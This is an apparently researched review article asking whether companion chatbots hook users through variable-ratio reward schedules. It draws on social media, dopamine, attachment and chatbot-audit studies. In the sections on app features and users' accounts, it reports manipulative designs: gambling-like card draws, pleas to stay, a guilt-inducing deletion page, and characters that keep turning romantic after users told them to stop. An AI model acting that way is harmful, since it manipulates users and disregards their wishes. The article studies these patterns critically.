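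Other things people do on phones are more like a ratio schedule. Each swipe through a short-video feed brings another video immediately, so someone who swipes twice as fast sees about twice as many good ones. Messaging a friend falls in between, because more messages often bring more replies, at least until the friend tires of them. These comparisons are analogies based on how the apps work.

### Posting for likes

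The best evidence that social rewards work like food or money comes from Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Their model treats posting for likes like pressing a lever for food, and is meant to explain how long people wait before posting again.

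The model adapts a theory of how fast animals work for rewards. In a simple version, someone who waits a time τ between posts pays two costs. Posting in quick succession takes effort, which we can write as C/τ. Waiting means missing out on likes, which costs R̄τ if likes come at an average rate R̄. The total is smallest when

τ = √(C/R̄)

If likes come in four times as fast, the best wait between posts is half as long. People don't know the average rate of likes (R̄) in advance, so in the model they adjust their estimate after each post, depending on whether it did better or worse than expected.

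This model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which each person posted at a steady average pace. When a user's estimated recent rewards were high, the next post came about 18% sooner than when they were low, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the forums the difference was between 8% and 18%. These results are correlational. Someone on holiday may post more often and also have better pictures, in which case the holiday explains both the likes and the posting.

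To test for cause and effect, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes on an imitation social network for 25 minutes. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, so likes do affect how quickly people post, at least over 25 minutes.

But the experiment changed how many likes people got, not how predictable they were. In both halves, the number varied at random over a range of ten. We also cannot use the model to identify which schedule people are on, because it predicts faster posting for higher rewards on both ratio and interval schedules. The experiment therefore supports the claim that social approval is a reinforcer, but it does not test the claim about unpredictability.

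### Posting out of habit

Heavy users may be posting mostly out of habit. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think of a habit as a behavior that a familiar setting triggers automatically, even when the original reward no longer matters much. If heavy users do post out of habit, changing the setting should disrupt their posting. Anderson and Wood (2021) found that a 2008 redesign of Facebook disrupted posting only for frequent users.

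*Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior* (Anderson and Wood, 2023) compared how habitual and occasional users respond to other people's reactions and comments. The more habitual posters were less likely to change how often they posted when these rewards changed. This counts against the idea that heavy users are chasing each new like. But continuing to post after likes fall is also consistent with the partial-reinforcement extinction effect, so unpredictable likes might have helped build the habit.

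In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the influence of both reward and habit in the same people. They fitted seven models to 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace, and fitted better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. People who posted more often relied more on habit, but the association was weak (a standardised coefficient of about 0.11). Turner and colleagues only observed existing behaviour, so they cannot tell whether habit leads to frequent posting or the other way round.

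Turner and colleagues also doubt their own assumption that likes follow a ratio schedule. In their model, the number of likes on a post does not depend on how long someone waited before posting it. But posting often might make the platform show someone's posts to more people, or it might tire their followers.

Many people call their heavy social media use an addiction, but Anderson and Wood think most of them are wrong. Based on their 2025 survey of 1,204 American adults, they concluded that habit drives most excessive use, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction* reports that 18% of users at least partly agreed that they were addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms of possible addiction, such as cravings and withdrawal. Anderson and Wood also counted 4,383 American news articles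 over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

The distinction could affect what helps. Someone who checks an app out of boredom on the bus might benefit from moving its icon or leaving the phone in a bag, however the app schedules its rewards.

### Dopamine and uncertainty

The popular explanation of why unpredictable rewards are compelling involves dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Many dopamine neurons seem to respond to reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Suppose a reward worth 1 comes with probability p, and the animal has learned to expect p. The error is then 1 − p when the reward comes and −p when it doesn't.

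Once an animal has learned that a reward is certain, the reward produces no prediction error. An uncertain reward keeps producing errors however long the animal has to learn. If p is the probability of reward, the average size of these errors, ignoring sign, is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.5. Haw's machine paid on 39% of presses, which is close to that value.

*Engineered highs* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to compare gambling with drugs. Drugs of abuse act on dopamine directly, and an unpredictable win might have a similar effect because the brain can never fully learn to expect it. According to the article, the effect should also depend on how quickly people find out the result and how often they can try again. Slot machines and phones both give quick results and let people try again often.

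This argument has a gap, because the positive and negative errors cancel out. At p = 0.5, the error is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so an animal should learn to value the gamble half as much as a certain reward. Uncertainty adds to that value only if good surprises count for more than bad ones or if uncertainty itself raises dopamine.

Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz reported evidence for the second possibility in 2003. They showed monkeys pictures that signalled different chances of getting juice about two seconds later, and recorded from dopamine neurons while the monkeys waited. Besides the usual bursts, they saw activity that built up slowly during the wait and was strongest when the chance of juice was 50%. They suggested this might help explain the appeal of gambling. Yael Niv and colleagues offered a more ordinary explanation in 2005. Dopamine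 neurons can fire much faster than their resting rate, but that rate is low and cannot fall below zero, so averaging positive and negative prediction errors over many trials could create a build-up that does not occur on any single trial.

Researchers now disagree about whether dopamine signals prediction error. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine instead helps animals look back from a reward to work out what caused it. When they gave mice sugar water at random times, the dopamine response to each drop grew with experience, although the drops never became less random. A standard prediction-error model does not explain this growth. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues replied that prediction-error models can explain much of the evidence if they represent the animal's situation properly.

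Neither side denies that unexpected rewards trigger dopamine release. But researchers still disagree about what the dopamine signal does, so its release alone doesn't explain much about why people keep checking their phones.

### Wanting more without enjoying it more

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems. Wanting, the drive to pursue something, depends heavily on dopamine. Liking, the pleasure of having it, depends more on the brain's own opioids. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will not seek food, but they still make the facial expressions rats make when something tastes good. In addiction, according to the theory, repeated drug use makes wanting more and more sensitive to reminders of the drug, while liking stays the same or fades.

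Patrick Anselme, working with Berridge and Mike Robinson, suggested that uncertainty can increase wanting too. In a 2013 experiment, they put a lever into a rat's cage shortly before food was due. The food did not depend on anything the rat did, but many rats still approached the lever and bit it. They did this more when both the arrival and the amount of food were uncertain. Anselme's explanation is evolutionary. An animal that loses interest whenever food becomes unreliable will starve, so wanting food more when it is hard to find may help animals survive.

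This is causal evidence in rats, but it isn't quite evidence about variable-ratio schedules, because the rats did not have to respond. If Anselme is right, uncertainty could make a companion's affection more attractive even when that affection doesn't depend on how much the user writes.

Some experiments with people show a similar effect. In 2015 Luxi Shen and colleagues offered people money to drink a large amount of water in two minutes. Forty-three percent of those offered a guaranteed $2 finished, compared with 70% of those offered either $1 or $2 at random, even though the random prize was never more than $2. In 2019 Shen and colleagues also found that people repeated a task more often for uncertain rewards, but only if they learned immediately what they had won.

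These experiments are probably the best causal evidence that unpredictability motivates people, since they changed the certainty of the prize without making it more valuable. The reward always came and varied only in size, more like the replies of a friend who always answers but is sometimes warmer than usual. A slot machine, by contrast, pays nothing on most presses. The results don't fit easily with the field studies in which uncertain bonuses made workers less productive. Perhaps uncertainty is more fun when the stakes are small.

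If social media apps work like addictive drugs, heavy users should want them unusually strongly compared with how much they enjoy them. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, tested this by having people choose whether to exert effort to earn time on TikTok. In the first experiment, 95 people made these choices for both TikTok and Netflix. They wanted the two about equally (the data were roughly three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one), but they liked TikTok less. The gap between wanting and liking therefore came from lower enjoyment rather than stronger craving.

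The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. The first group did not show clearly stronger wanting. Gunschera and colleagues also removed TikTok's colour and sound. People then enjoyed it much less, but their measured wanting hardly changed.

That last result is hard to interpret. It might mean that wanting persisted without liking, as in a habit, but people who felt addicted did not show this pattern more than the others. It might also mean that the measure of wanting, a general willingness to make an effort for a reward, was too insensitive to detect the change. TikTok also differs from Netflix in many ways besides unpredictability, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of unpredictability.

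Brain imaging has not settled the question either. *Testing dopaminergic markers of problematic social media use using neuromelanin-sensitive MRI* (2026) used scans of a pigment linked to dopamine. A possible difference in 99 small regions of the images was not significant after statistical correction, and the study recommends looking beyond dopamine. Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?* (2026) notes that most research on social media and the brain is correlational, so even a clear difference would not show that social media had caused it.

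### Uncertain affection

The research closest to companion AI is about people who are unsure whether someone likes them. In 2011 Erin Whitchurch, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert told 47 female students that men at other universities had looked at their Facebook profiles. Each woman then saw the profiles of four of these men, all fictitious. Some women were told that these were the men who liked them most, some that the men had given them average ratings, and some that it could be either.

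The women who did not know how much the men liked them were the most attracted to the men, even more than the women who knew that the men liked them most. They also reported thinking about the men more, which partly explained the attraction. This is causal evidence that uncertainty can increase attraction, but it comes from one small experiment.

Gurit Birnbaum and colleagues found the opposite in a series of studies in 2018. In one, single people chatted online with someone they believed was another participant but who was working with the researchers. Afterwards, some got a sign that their partner was interested in them, while others were left unsure. Those who felt surer of the partner's interest found the partner more sexually attractive. In studies of existing couples, people who were less certain of their partner's interest also felt less desire. Birnbaum and colleagues think people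 hold back their desire to protect themselves from rejection.

The two experiments may have produced different results because their participants were uncertain about different things. The worst that Whitchurch's participants could learn was that four strangers considered them average, while Birnbaum's participants had just talked to someone who might not want to talk to them again. Uncertainty might be enjoyable when every possible answer is fairly pleasant and off-putting when one of them is rejection. If so, a partner who is always friendly and occasionally especially affectionate could be more attractive than one who is sometimes cold, even if both are equally unpredictable.

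Neither experiment involved a schedule of reinforcement in the strict sense. Whitchurch's participants did nothing to earn the men's interest, and Birnbaum's had only one conversation. No participant received affection repeatedly after a varying number of messages, and none had it withdrawn to test how long they would keep trying. Applying either result to months of conversation with a chatbot is therefore an analogy, and so is applying the results from slot machines.

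## Do companion chatbots deliver affection on a variable-ratio schedule?

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, they mostly don't. A companion chatbot answers almost every message, usually warmly, so affection comes on a nearly continuous schedule. Companion apps do contain random-ratio schedules, but the clearest ones are for extras such as collectible cards. Ordinary replies vary mainly in quality, which is not the kind of unpredictability Ferster and Skinner studied.

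### Features and their schedules

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) describes the features of companion apps in detail. In November 2025, the researchers picked five popular apps that simulate a relationship with a customisable character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script through each app, first as a new user and later as a paying subscriber, and checked for notifications after 4 and 25 hours away. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a review for the American digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, describes some further features.

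| Feature | What the user does | What comes back | Closest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | Sends a message | A reply every time, usually a warm one | Continuous |
| Regenerate or swipe button | Rejects a reply and asks for another | A new reply every time, but only sometimes a better one | Random-ratio, if only a better reply counts |
| Card draws and slot games (Linky) | Spends in-app currency | A random result, occasionally a rare card | Random-ratio |
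| Relationship levels (Linky, Paradot, Replika) | Does things that count towards the next level | New features, such as more "intimacy" | Fixed-ratio, or progressive-ratio if each level costs more |
| Log-in streaks (Replika) | Opens the app on consecutive days | Rewards to spend on the character | Fixed-interval |
| Messages the app sends first (Linky) | Nothing | A message at an unpredictable time | None that depends on a response |
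| Refusals and filters | Sends a message | Usually the reply they wanted, sometimes a blocked one | Intermittent by accident |
| Outages | Keeps trying to get in | Access, once the service returns | Variable-interval |
| Lost memories | Reminds the character of something | Recognition, some of the time | Intermittent by accident |

Ordinary replies matter most because they make up nearly all of the conversation. In all five apps, Rauh and colleagues found characters that expressed openness, vulnerability and longing from the start, and claimed a connection with the user very soon after the first exchange. A new user gets affection before doing anything to earn it. Chatbots reply even to a goodbye, sometimes with a plea to stay. The random delays that some apps reportedly insert change only when the reply comes. However, the researcher sent only a few messages in each app, so the walk-through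 can't show whether the characters become less affectionate after a few months.

Within the conversation itself, the regenerate button is the feature most like a slot machine. Many chatbots let the user discard a reply and have the model write a new one. If one reply in four would satisfy a particular user, each press has roughly a one-in-four chance of success, and the number of presses needed follows the same probability distribution as the number of pulls needed to win on a slot machine with those odds. Unlike a gambler, though, the user partly sets the odds by being more or less picky, and can improve them by rewording the message.

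Linky has the clearest random-ratio schedules. Its users can spend in-app currency on random draws of cards of varying rarity, and its game centre includes slot-machine games. These features use the mechanics of gambling and could be addictive in the same way. But the prize is a card, and the characters' ordinary replies don't depend on winning one.

Relationship levels are a better example of an app making people work for affection. Linky, Paradot and Replika all track the user's relationship with a character, and certain actions raise its level and unlock features such as more "intimacy". If every level takes the same number of actions, the schedule is fixed-ratio, like the café card. If each level takes more than the last, it is progressive-ratio, like the schedule on which the rats in the earlier experiment worked for amphetamine. For example, if the first level takes 10 messages, the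 second 20 and so on, the tenth takes 100 and the first ten take 550 altogether.

Neither kind of level involves chance. If people behaved like pigeons on a large fixed ratio, they would take a break after reaching a new level. But Rauh and colleagues saw levels in Paradot go up suddenly without explanation. A regular rule in the software can still look random to a user who doesn't know it.

Streaks are even less like slot machines. Joshi and colleagues describe how Replika rewards users who log in on consecutive days. Users can spend the rewards on clothes and furniture for the character, or on changing its personality. If only one log-in a day counts, opening the app twenty times earns no more than opening it once. This resembles a fixed-interval schedule, where the first response after a set time earns the reward, except that missing a day breaks the streak.

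Messages that the app sends first are harder to classify. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky sent large volumes of them, and that it was often unclear whether they came from AI characters or from other people. Psychologists use the term "variable-time schedule" for rewards that arrive at unpredictable moments whatever the animal does. Such rewards don't teach the animal to do anything in particular, but a notification is also a cue. Someone who opens the app after seeing one always finds a message, so that habit gets continuous reinforcement. Someone who checks the app without a notification is in the same position as the person checking an inbox.

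### Random wording and random affection

The best-known argument that ordinary replies work like a slot machine comes from Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon, whose four "dark addiction patterns" came up earlier. *Four dark addiction patterns in AI chatbot interfaces including dopamine mechanisms* (2026), an online summary of their paper, states that varying answers make the reward uncertain, and that uncertain rewards tend to increase dopamine release. Text that appears word by word signals that a reward is coming, much as the graphics on a slot machine do. Notifications add the impression that the chatbot cares and wants to talk. The summary also notes that Shen and Yoon inferred the dopamine effects from neuroscience and did not measure them in chatbot users.

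Joshi and colleagues rely on this argument when they include "variable rewards" in their list of 37 dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate or deceive users. They collected patterns known from other technologies and worked out how each might appear in chatbots. They add that companies could strengthen the effect of variable rewards by making replies more random, but they give no example of a company doing this to keep people talking.

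The argument runs together two things that can vary separately: what the reply says and whether it is affectionate. A language model gives each possible next word a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. An option with score s has probability

P = e^(s/T) / (the sum of e^(s/T) over all the options)

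Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses between whole openings for a reply to someone who has just got home. "I missed you" scores 2, "How was your day, love?" scores 1, and "What do you want?" scores −3. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, so the user can't predict the exact opening, but it will almost certainly be affectionate. At a temperature of 2, the wording is less predictable (about 59%, 36% and 5%), but 19 replies in 20 are still warm. Raising the temperature enough to make cold replies common would probably also make the character talk nonsense.

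Random sampling therefore makes affection intermittent only if the model was already fairly likely to give a cold reply. Otherwise every reply is affectionate, though the wording and quality of the affection vary.

Research on schedules of reinforcement is about whether the reward comes. Ferster and Skinner's pigeons got either grain or nothing. Researchers treat variation in how good the reward is as a matter of reward size, or magnitude, and the findings about schedules don't automatically apply to it. In the momentum experiments with volunteers, for instance, the frequency of rewards mattered more consistently than their size.

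If a chatbot's replies are worth either 8 or 10 to the user, and a machine pays either 0 or 18, with equal chances in each case, both are worth 9 on average. A user who expects the average is off by 1 each time with the chatbot and by 9 with the machine. The difference is even greater once the rewards stop. A worthless reply is an obvious change for the chatbot's user, but the person at the machine has been getting nothing half the time. By the earlier reasoning about runs of failures, that person should take longer to give up.

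Varying quality could still be harmful. Varied replies might motivate people, as an uncertain reward of $1 or $2 got people to drink more water, or they might simply prevent the boredom of hearing a character use the same endearment every night. Either effect would be a reason to worry about randomness, but a different reason from the one behind the slot-machine comparison.

The comparison to a variable-ratio schedule could still hold if a user has become so used to ordinary warmth that it no longer affects how much they write, and only the rare reply that moves them still works as a reinforcer. If one reply in twenty does that, more or less at random, the schedule is random-ratio with an average of twenty, even though all twenty replies were kind. The replies alone can't show whether this happens, because it depends on how users respond to them. Testing it would take an experiment that varied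 the share of outstanding replies while keeping the rest equally warm, and nobody seems to have run one.

### What heavy users describe

People who feel addicted to chatbots mostly say they get what they want from them very reliably. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched 14 Reddit communities for posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They analysed 334 posts and comments in which people discussed their own addictive use. Shen and Yoon were both in the group, so they were partly testing their earlier ideas against users' accounts.

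They found three types of addiction. In 125 cases, people were absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In another 86, people were emotionally attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or relative, and in 13 they couldn't stop asking questions. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbot use taking over the person's thoughts or behaviour, 23% described failed attempts to cut down, and 19% described feeling bad when they couldn't use the chatbot.

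Shen and colleagues named the common thread the "AI Genie" phenomenon, meaning users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. That is close to the opposite of a slot machine, where the player can't ask for a win. Among the attached users, 13 entries pointed to the chatbot's agreeableness. One person with low self-esteem got hooked on its validation and love, and liked having someone there around the clock to pay endless compliments. Shen and colleagues describe this positivity as predictable.

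Their results support agreeable replies and immediate display, two of the four patterns in the 2025 paper. They do not list unpredictable replies among the main design features for any of the three types. The closest account comes from someone who used chatbots to look things up and said the unmatched variety of new responses had ruined their attention span. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Yoon said that deliberate design decisions by some companies were contributing to addiction. The article's examples were agreeableness, customisation, instant feedback and a guilt-inducing message on Character.AI's account deletion page.

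These Reddit posts are weak evidence about what keeps people writing to their companions. The numbers are small, and people who post about addiction are not typical users. People are also bad at identifying what reinforces their behavior. A regular gambler might say that slot machines are fun without mentioning the payout schedule. The posts are better evidence against the part of the slot-machine claim that says affection is intermittent, since someone whose companion was often cold would probably have noticed and complained.

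Some users deliberately make affection scarce. One person in the study wrote "slow-burn" romances, in which affection is supposed to develop slowly, with chatbots playing a television character. Fiction of this kind is probably the first place to look for a ratio schedule in ordinary chatbot conversation, although the user chooses the delay and can end it with a single message.

Teenagers also emphasise availability. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used a language model to pick out Reddit posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. One of the largest groups, with 1,553 posts, was about AI as an always-available source of emotional support. One user valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. Another said the chatbot gave them most of what they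 wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations.

In some of these accounts, the problem was too much affection. Users reported that characters turned romantic or sexual after the user had set up a different relationship, such as parent and child, and sometimes after the user had told the character to stop. Affection that someone is trying to prevent is not a reinforcer for that person, however often it comes. These reports also suggest that at least some characters are hard to stop from showing affection.

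### Filters, outages and lost memories

Failures in companion apps introduce some of the unpredictability that ordinary replies lack. Rauh and colleagues recorded 33 software bugs, 25 cases of poor model output and seven problems that could have been either. The Paradot and Nomi apps crashed. Users of several apps complained in Google Play reviews that characters forgot basic facts about them.

If most messages still get a warm reply, though, the schedule stays close to continuous, and the earlier arithmetic implies that a few failures add very little persistence. Failures can also drive users away. One Reddit user in the study by Shen and colleagues got frustrated with Character.AI's content filter, looked for a chatbot without one, and then became hooked on that chatbot. Unlike laboratory pigeons on an intermittent schedule, which usually have no better key to peck, chatbot users can switch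 to a more reliable app, as this one did.

During an outage, unlike after a blocked reply, nothing the user writes can get through, and they can only try to get back in. Every attempt fails until the service returns, and the first one after that succeeds, so reloading the page is rewarded on a variable-interval schedule. This might explain why someone keeps checking during an outage, but not why they care so much.

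Some users become very distressed when they lose access. Namvarpour and colleagues quote one who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable, and another who built their own version of the platform because they couldn't stand waiting for access. According to frustration theory, a history of missed rewards should have prepared them for a gap. A user who panics when the service disappears seems more like someone who has been able to rely on it. But people might also panic when separated from someone they are attached to, so the reward schedule may have little to do with it.

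Memory lapses come closest to intermittent affection, because the character still answers but no longer seems to know the user. One teenager kept supplying reminders while the character kept forgetting. If reminders work now and then, reminding is reinforced intermittently, and users might keep doing it for a long time. Yet the users who describe this sound weary of it. Namvarpour and colleagues call it emotional labour, which people also do in human relationships without hoping for an unpredictable reward.

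### An audit of 47,000 turns

All of this evidence comes from short walk-throughs and from what users remember. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations themselves. It uses 145 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and 386 from a study in which 110 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. Together, the transcripts contain about 47,000 turns, counting both users' and chatbots' messages.

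A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress with an outside cause, a request for help, or no vulnerability, and each chatbot reply into one of seven. Chu and colleagues then estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the preferences that would explain it. On the whole, the estimates predicted new conversations about as well as simple counting did.

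By their labels, 6% of the chatbots' replies were relational caring, such as promising to be there for the user, and 11% were emotional validation. If those are the affectionate replies, about one in six replies was affectionate, which seems at first to support the slot-machine claim.

But the categories were not designed to measure warmth. Each reply got a single label, so a sympathetic sentence followed by a question counted as a question, and sympathy followed by advice counted as advice. Questions and advice made up another third of the replies. Nearly half fell under "other", which covered small talk and light roleplay, where a chatbot can be very affectionate.

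Labelling errors can also make a steady schedule look random. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, Gemini had found only 48% of the replies that one of them considered caring, and 30% of those that the other did. If a chatbot were caring in every reply and the labels caught 40% of them roughly at random, the record would show a random-ratio schedule with an average of one caring reply in every two and a half.

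Even taken at face value, the replies don't follow a slot machine's rule, because the kind of reply depended on what the user had just written. Requests for help mostly got practical support, and small talk mostly got small talk. Also knowing the chatbot's previous reply raised the share of correct predictions by 5 to 18 percentage points. A user could learn from this pattern, perhaps that describing distress brings sympathy. That might be a worrying lesson, but the sympathy would depend on what the user wrote rather than on luck.

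The audit also provides a little evidence about whether affection becomes scarcer as people get attached. An app that gradually raised its ratio, as Ferster and Skinner did with their pigeons, would give affection less often to committed users than to new ones. With GPT-4.1, the share of requests for help that got caring replies was about 10 percentage points higher for users who felt a strong bond with AI companions than for other users. Chu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and it compares different people instead of following the same people over time.

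GPT-4.1 did ask fewer follow-up questions over the four weeks when users were distressed. For distress without an outside cause, the chance of such a question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while the chance of setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere rose by about 4. Some users may have felt this as a loss of warmth, but a steady change in one direction does not fit a variable-ratio schedule.

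Chu and colleagues also excluded transcripts in which the user played a fictional character or told a story. That made sense for a study of how chatbots respond to real distress, but it removed the slow-burn romances in which affection is most likely to be scarce.

### Logs that would settle it

To identify the schedule, researchers would need conversation logs with a warmth score for every reply, separate from its usefulness. They would also need to know what the user wrote before each reply, how many messages the user had sent since the last warm reply, how much time had passed, and whether the user had pressed the regenerate button.

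The most informative number would be h(n), the chance that a reply is warm when the user has sent n messages since the last warm one. If affection is continuous, h(1) is 1 and longer gaps never occur. On a random-ratio schedule, h(n) is the same for every n, because a warm reply doesn't become more likely as messages accumulate. On a variable-ratio schedule with a longest possible wait, h(n) reaches 1 by the end of that wait. On an interval schedule, the chance depends on the time since the last warm reply and hardly at all on n. Researchers could separate the effect of message count from that of elapsed time by comparing people who write quickly with people who write slowly.

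Researchers would also have to repeat the analysis with different cut-offs for what counts as warm. The same log might look like continuous reinforcement if any kind word counts, but like a random-ratio schedule if only the most moving replies do. The relevant cut-off is the level of warmth at which replies start to change how soon or how much people write back. Even then, people already in a talkative mood may both draw out warmer replies and write more, so an experiment would have to vary the warmth at random to isolate its effect.

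Nobody appears to have published logs coded in this way. Chu and colleagues have released their code and will share the labelled data with researchers who have ethics approval. However, those labels don't measure warmth, and scoring it would require the raw transcripts, which they are not releasing. The companies have far more conversations than any outside researcher, and for Character.AI and Replika the audit had to rely on the few that users donated.

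## How does human attachment differ from conditioned behaviour?

Even complete conversation logs would show only when and how much people write to a companion, not whether they are attached to it. Some learning theorists have argued that attachment is no different from conditioned behaviour, because what we call love in a baby is a set of responses that its caregivers have rewarded. Attachment theorists think that the young evolved a system for staying close to a protector, and that this system follows different rules from conditioned behaviour such as lever pressing. The two sides disagree most sharply about how reliable comfort affects a baby, which matters here because companion chatbots offer very reliable comfort.

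### Cloth mothers and wire mothers

People go on loving their mothers long after their mothers stop feeding them, but a light or tone that signals food soon loses its appeal once the food stops coming. Harry Harlow, who studied monkeys at the University of Wisconsin, saw this difference as a problem for the view, held by most psychologists in the 1950s, that babies love their mothers because their mothers feed them. On that view, a baby comes to value its mother's face and touch because they go together with milk.

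*The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) described an experiment that separated food from comfort. Eight newborn rhesus monkeys lived in separate cages, each with two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Four monkeys got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother. A device recorded how long they spent on each mother. If feeding creates love, each group should have preferred the mother that fed it.

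Both groups still preferred the cloth mother after 165 days. Harlow reported the following year, in *Love in Infant Monkeys*, that the monkeys that fed from the wire mother stayed on her only as long as they needed to feed. They also responded to her less as they grew older, although every meal should have strengthened the link between her and milk.

Harlow then frightened the monkeys with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. They ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. After clinging to her for a while, they turned to look at the bear, and some even went up to it. In a strange room full of unfamiliar objects, they explored an object, returned to her and set out again. Without her, they crouched, rocked and screamed, and their distress scores were two to three times as high. The wire mother calmed them no more than an empty room did, even when they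 had never known any other mother.

The bond also lasted. Harlow took the cloth mothers away when the monkeys were about five and a half months old, and found little or no loss of interest 18 months later. He compared this to resistance to extinction, though it wasn't quite an extinction test because the monkeys still met the cloth mother from time to time and could usually hold her. In some tests, however, he put her under a clear plastic box. The monkeys were upset at first but soon used the box as a base for exploring, and were far calmer than without her.

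Four other monkeys had no surrogate mother for their first 250 days. When Harlow then gave them a cloth mother and a wire one, they screamed and kept away, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, roughly half as long as the original monkeys had. They also lost interest in her quickly after a separation. Both groups could get the same comfort from the cloth mother whenever they wanted it, so something other than the schedule, probably the age at which they met her, must explain why the original monkeys' bond lasted longer.

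These experiments are strong evidence against the feeding theory, but they don't rule out reinforcement. Skinner's definition puts no limit on what can be a reinforcer, so soft contact could be one. Harlow's results suggest that the cloth mother was. When he shut the monkeys in a dim box with a lever that briefly opened a window, they pressed it as much to see her as to see another monkey. The experiments also show that a strong bond can form without any unpredictability. Harlow boasted that the cloth mother was available 24 hours a day, had infinite patience and never scolded, qualities that a companion app might also advertise.

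### Bowlby's theory and the four markers

John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, was developing a theory that could explain Harlow's results. Predators were more likely to catch young primates that strayed from their protectors, so evolution favoured those that stayed close. In Bowlby's theory, fear, illness, tiredness or separation turns on a child's attachment system. Getting close to a particular person turns it off, and the child goes back to playing.

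Bowlby compared attachment behaviour to a thermostat, which stops the heating once the room is warm. This doesn't distinguish attachment from conditioning, because a rat also stops pressing a lever for food when it is full. But their long-term predictions differ. If comfort reinforces a child's bids for comfort, a child who always gets it should make more of them. On Bowlby's account, that child should make fewer, because a child who can count on comfort has less need to keep checking that it is there.

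Psychologists now recognise attachment by four markers.

| Marker | In a one-year-old | With a companion AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Follows a parent from room to room | Keeps the chat open through lunch and until bedtime |
| Safe haven | Runs to the parent when a dog barks | Turns to the companion first after bad news |
| Secure base | Plays further away while the parent is near | Goes to a daunting party because the companion will be there afterwards |
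| Separation distress | Cries when the parent leaves, and a stranger can't console them | Grieves when the service closes, and a similar chatbot doesn't help |

Some of these markers are weak evidence of attachment on their own. Gamblers stay close to their machines for hours, many of them gamble to escape a bad mood, and smokers become miserable without cigarettes. Refusing any substitute is stronger evidence, since a smoker can usually switch brands. The secure base is also hard to explain as a habit of using something, because it helps people leave and do other things.

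Attachment and use can move in opposite directions. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, describe earlier research in which relationships with chatbots went through exploratory, affective and stable stages. In the stable stage, people might talk to the chatbot less often even though the relationship still mattered a great deal to them. On an engagement metric, this would look like a loss of interest.

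### Does comforting a baby reward crying?

Crying seemed like a good test of the two theories. If comfort reinforces crying, babies whose mothers respond promptly should learn to cry more. Silvia Bell and Mary Ainsworth, who had worked with Bowlby, visited 26 mothers and their babies in Baltimore at regular intervals over the first year and recorded each bout of crying and how the mother responded.

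Bell and Ainsworth (1972), in *Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness*, found that babies whose mothers responded promptly and consistently came to cry less often and for less time, the opposite of what simple reinforcement predicts. Picking the baby up was the best way to end a bout of crying, but how quickly the mother came mattered more for the rest of the year than how well she could stop the crying. They concluded that by the end of the year, differences in crying reflected how mothers had responded rather than the babies' natural irritability.

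Jacob Gewirtz, a learning theorist, and Elizabeth Boyd disputed this conclusion in 1977. One problem was that the time a mother took to respond was also counted as part of the crying. Suppose a baby always settles one minute after its mother arrives. If she comes after one minute, the crying lasts two minutes, and if she comes after five, it lasts six. Slow mothers will then have babies who cry for longer, even if their slowness teaches the babies nothing. Bell and Ainsworth also compared a mother's delays in one quarter of the year with crying in the next. This helps, but a baby who is hard to soothe in March is often still hard to soothe in June, and may have worn its mother out.

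Gewirtz and Boyd also objected that Bell and Ainsworth had tested the frequency and duration of crying separately. Because the two are related, the risk of a false positive was hard to judge. According to *Does Maternal Responsiveness Increase Infant Crying?*, Ainsworth and Bell conceded that the critics were technically correct but defended the psychological validity of their work. They also came to put much more weight on the duration of crying than on its frequency.

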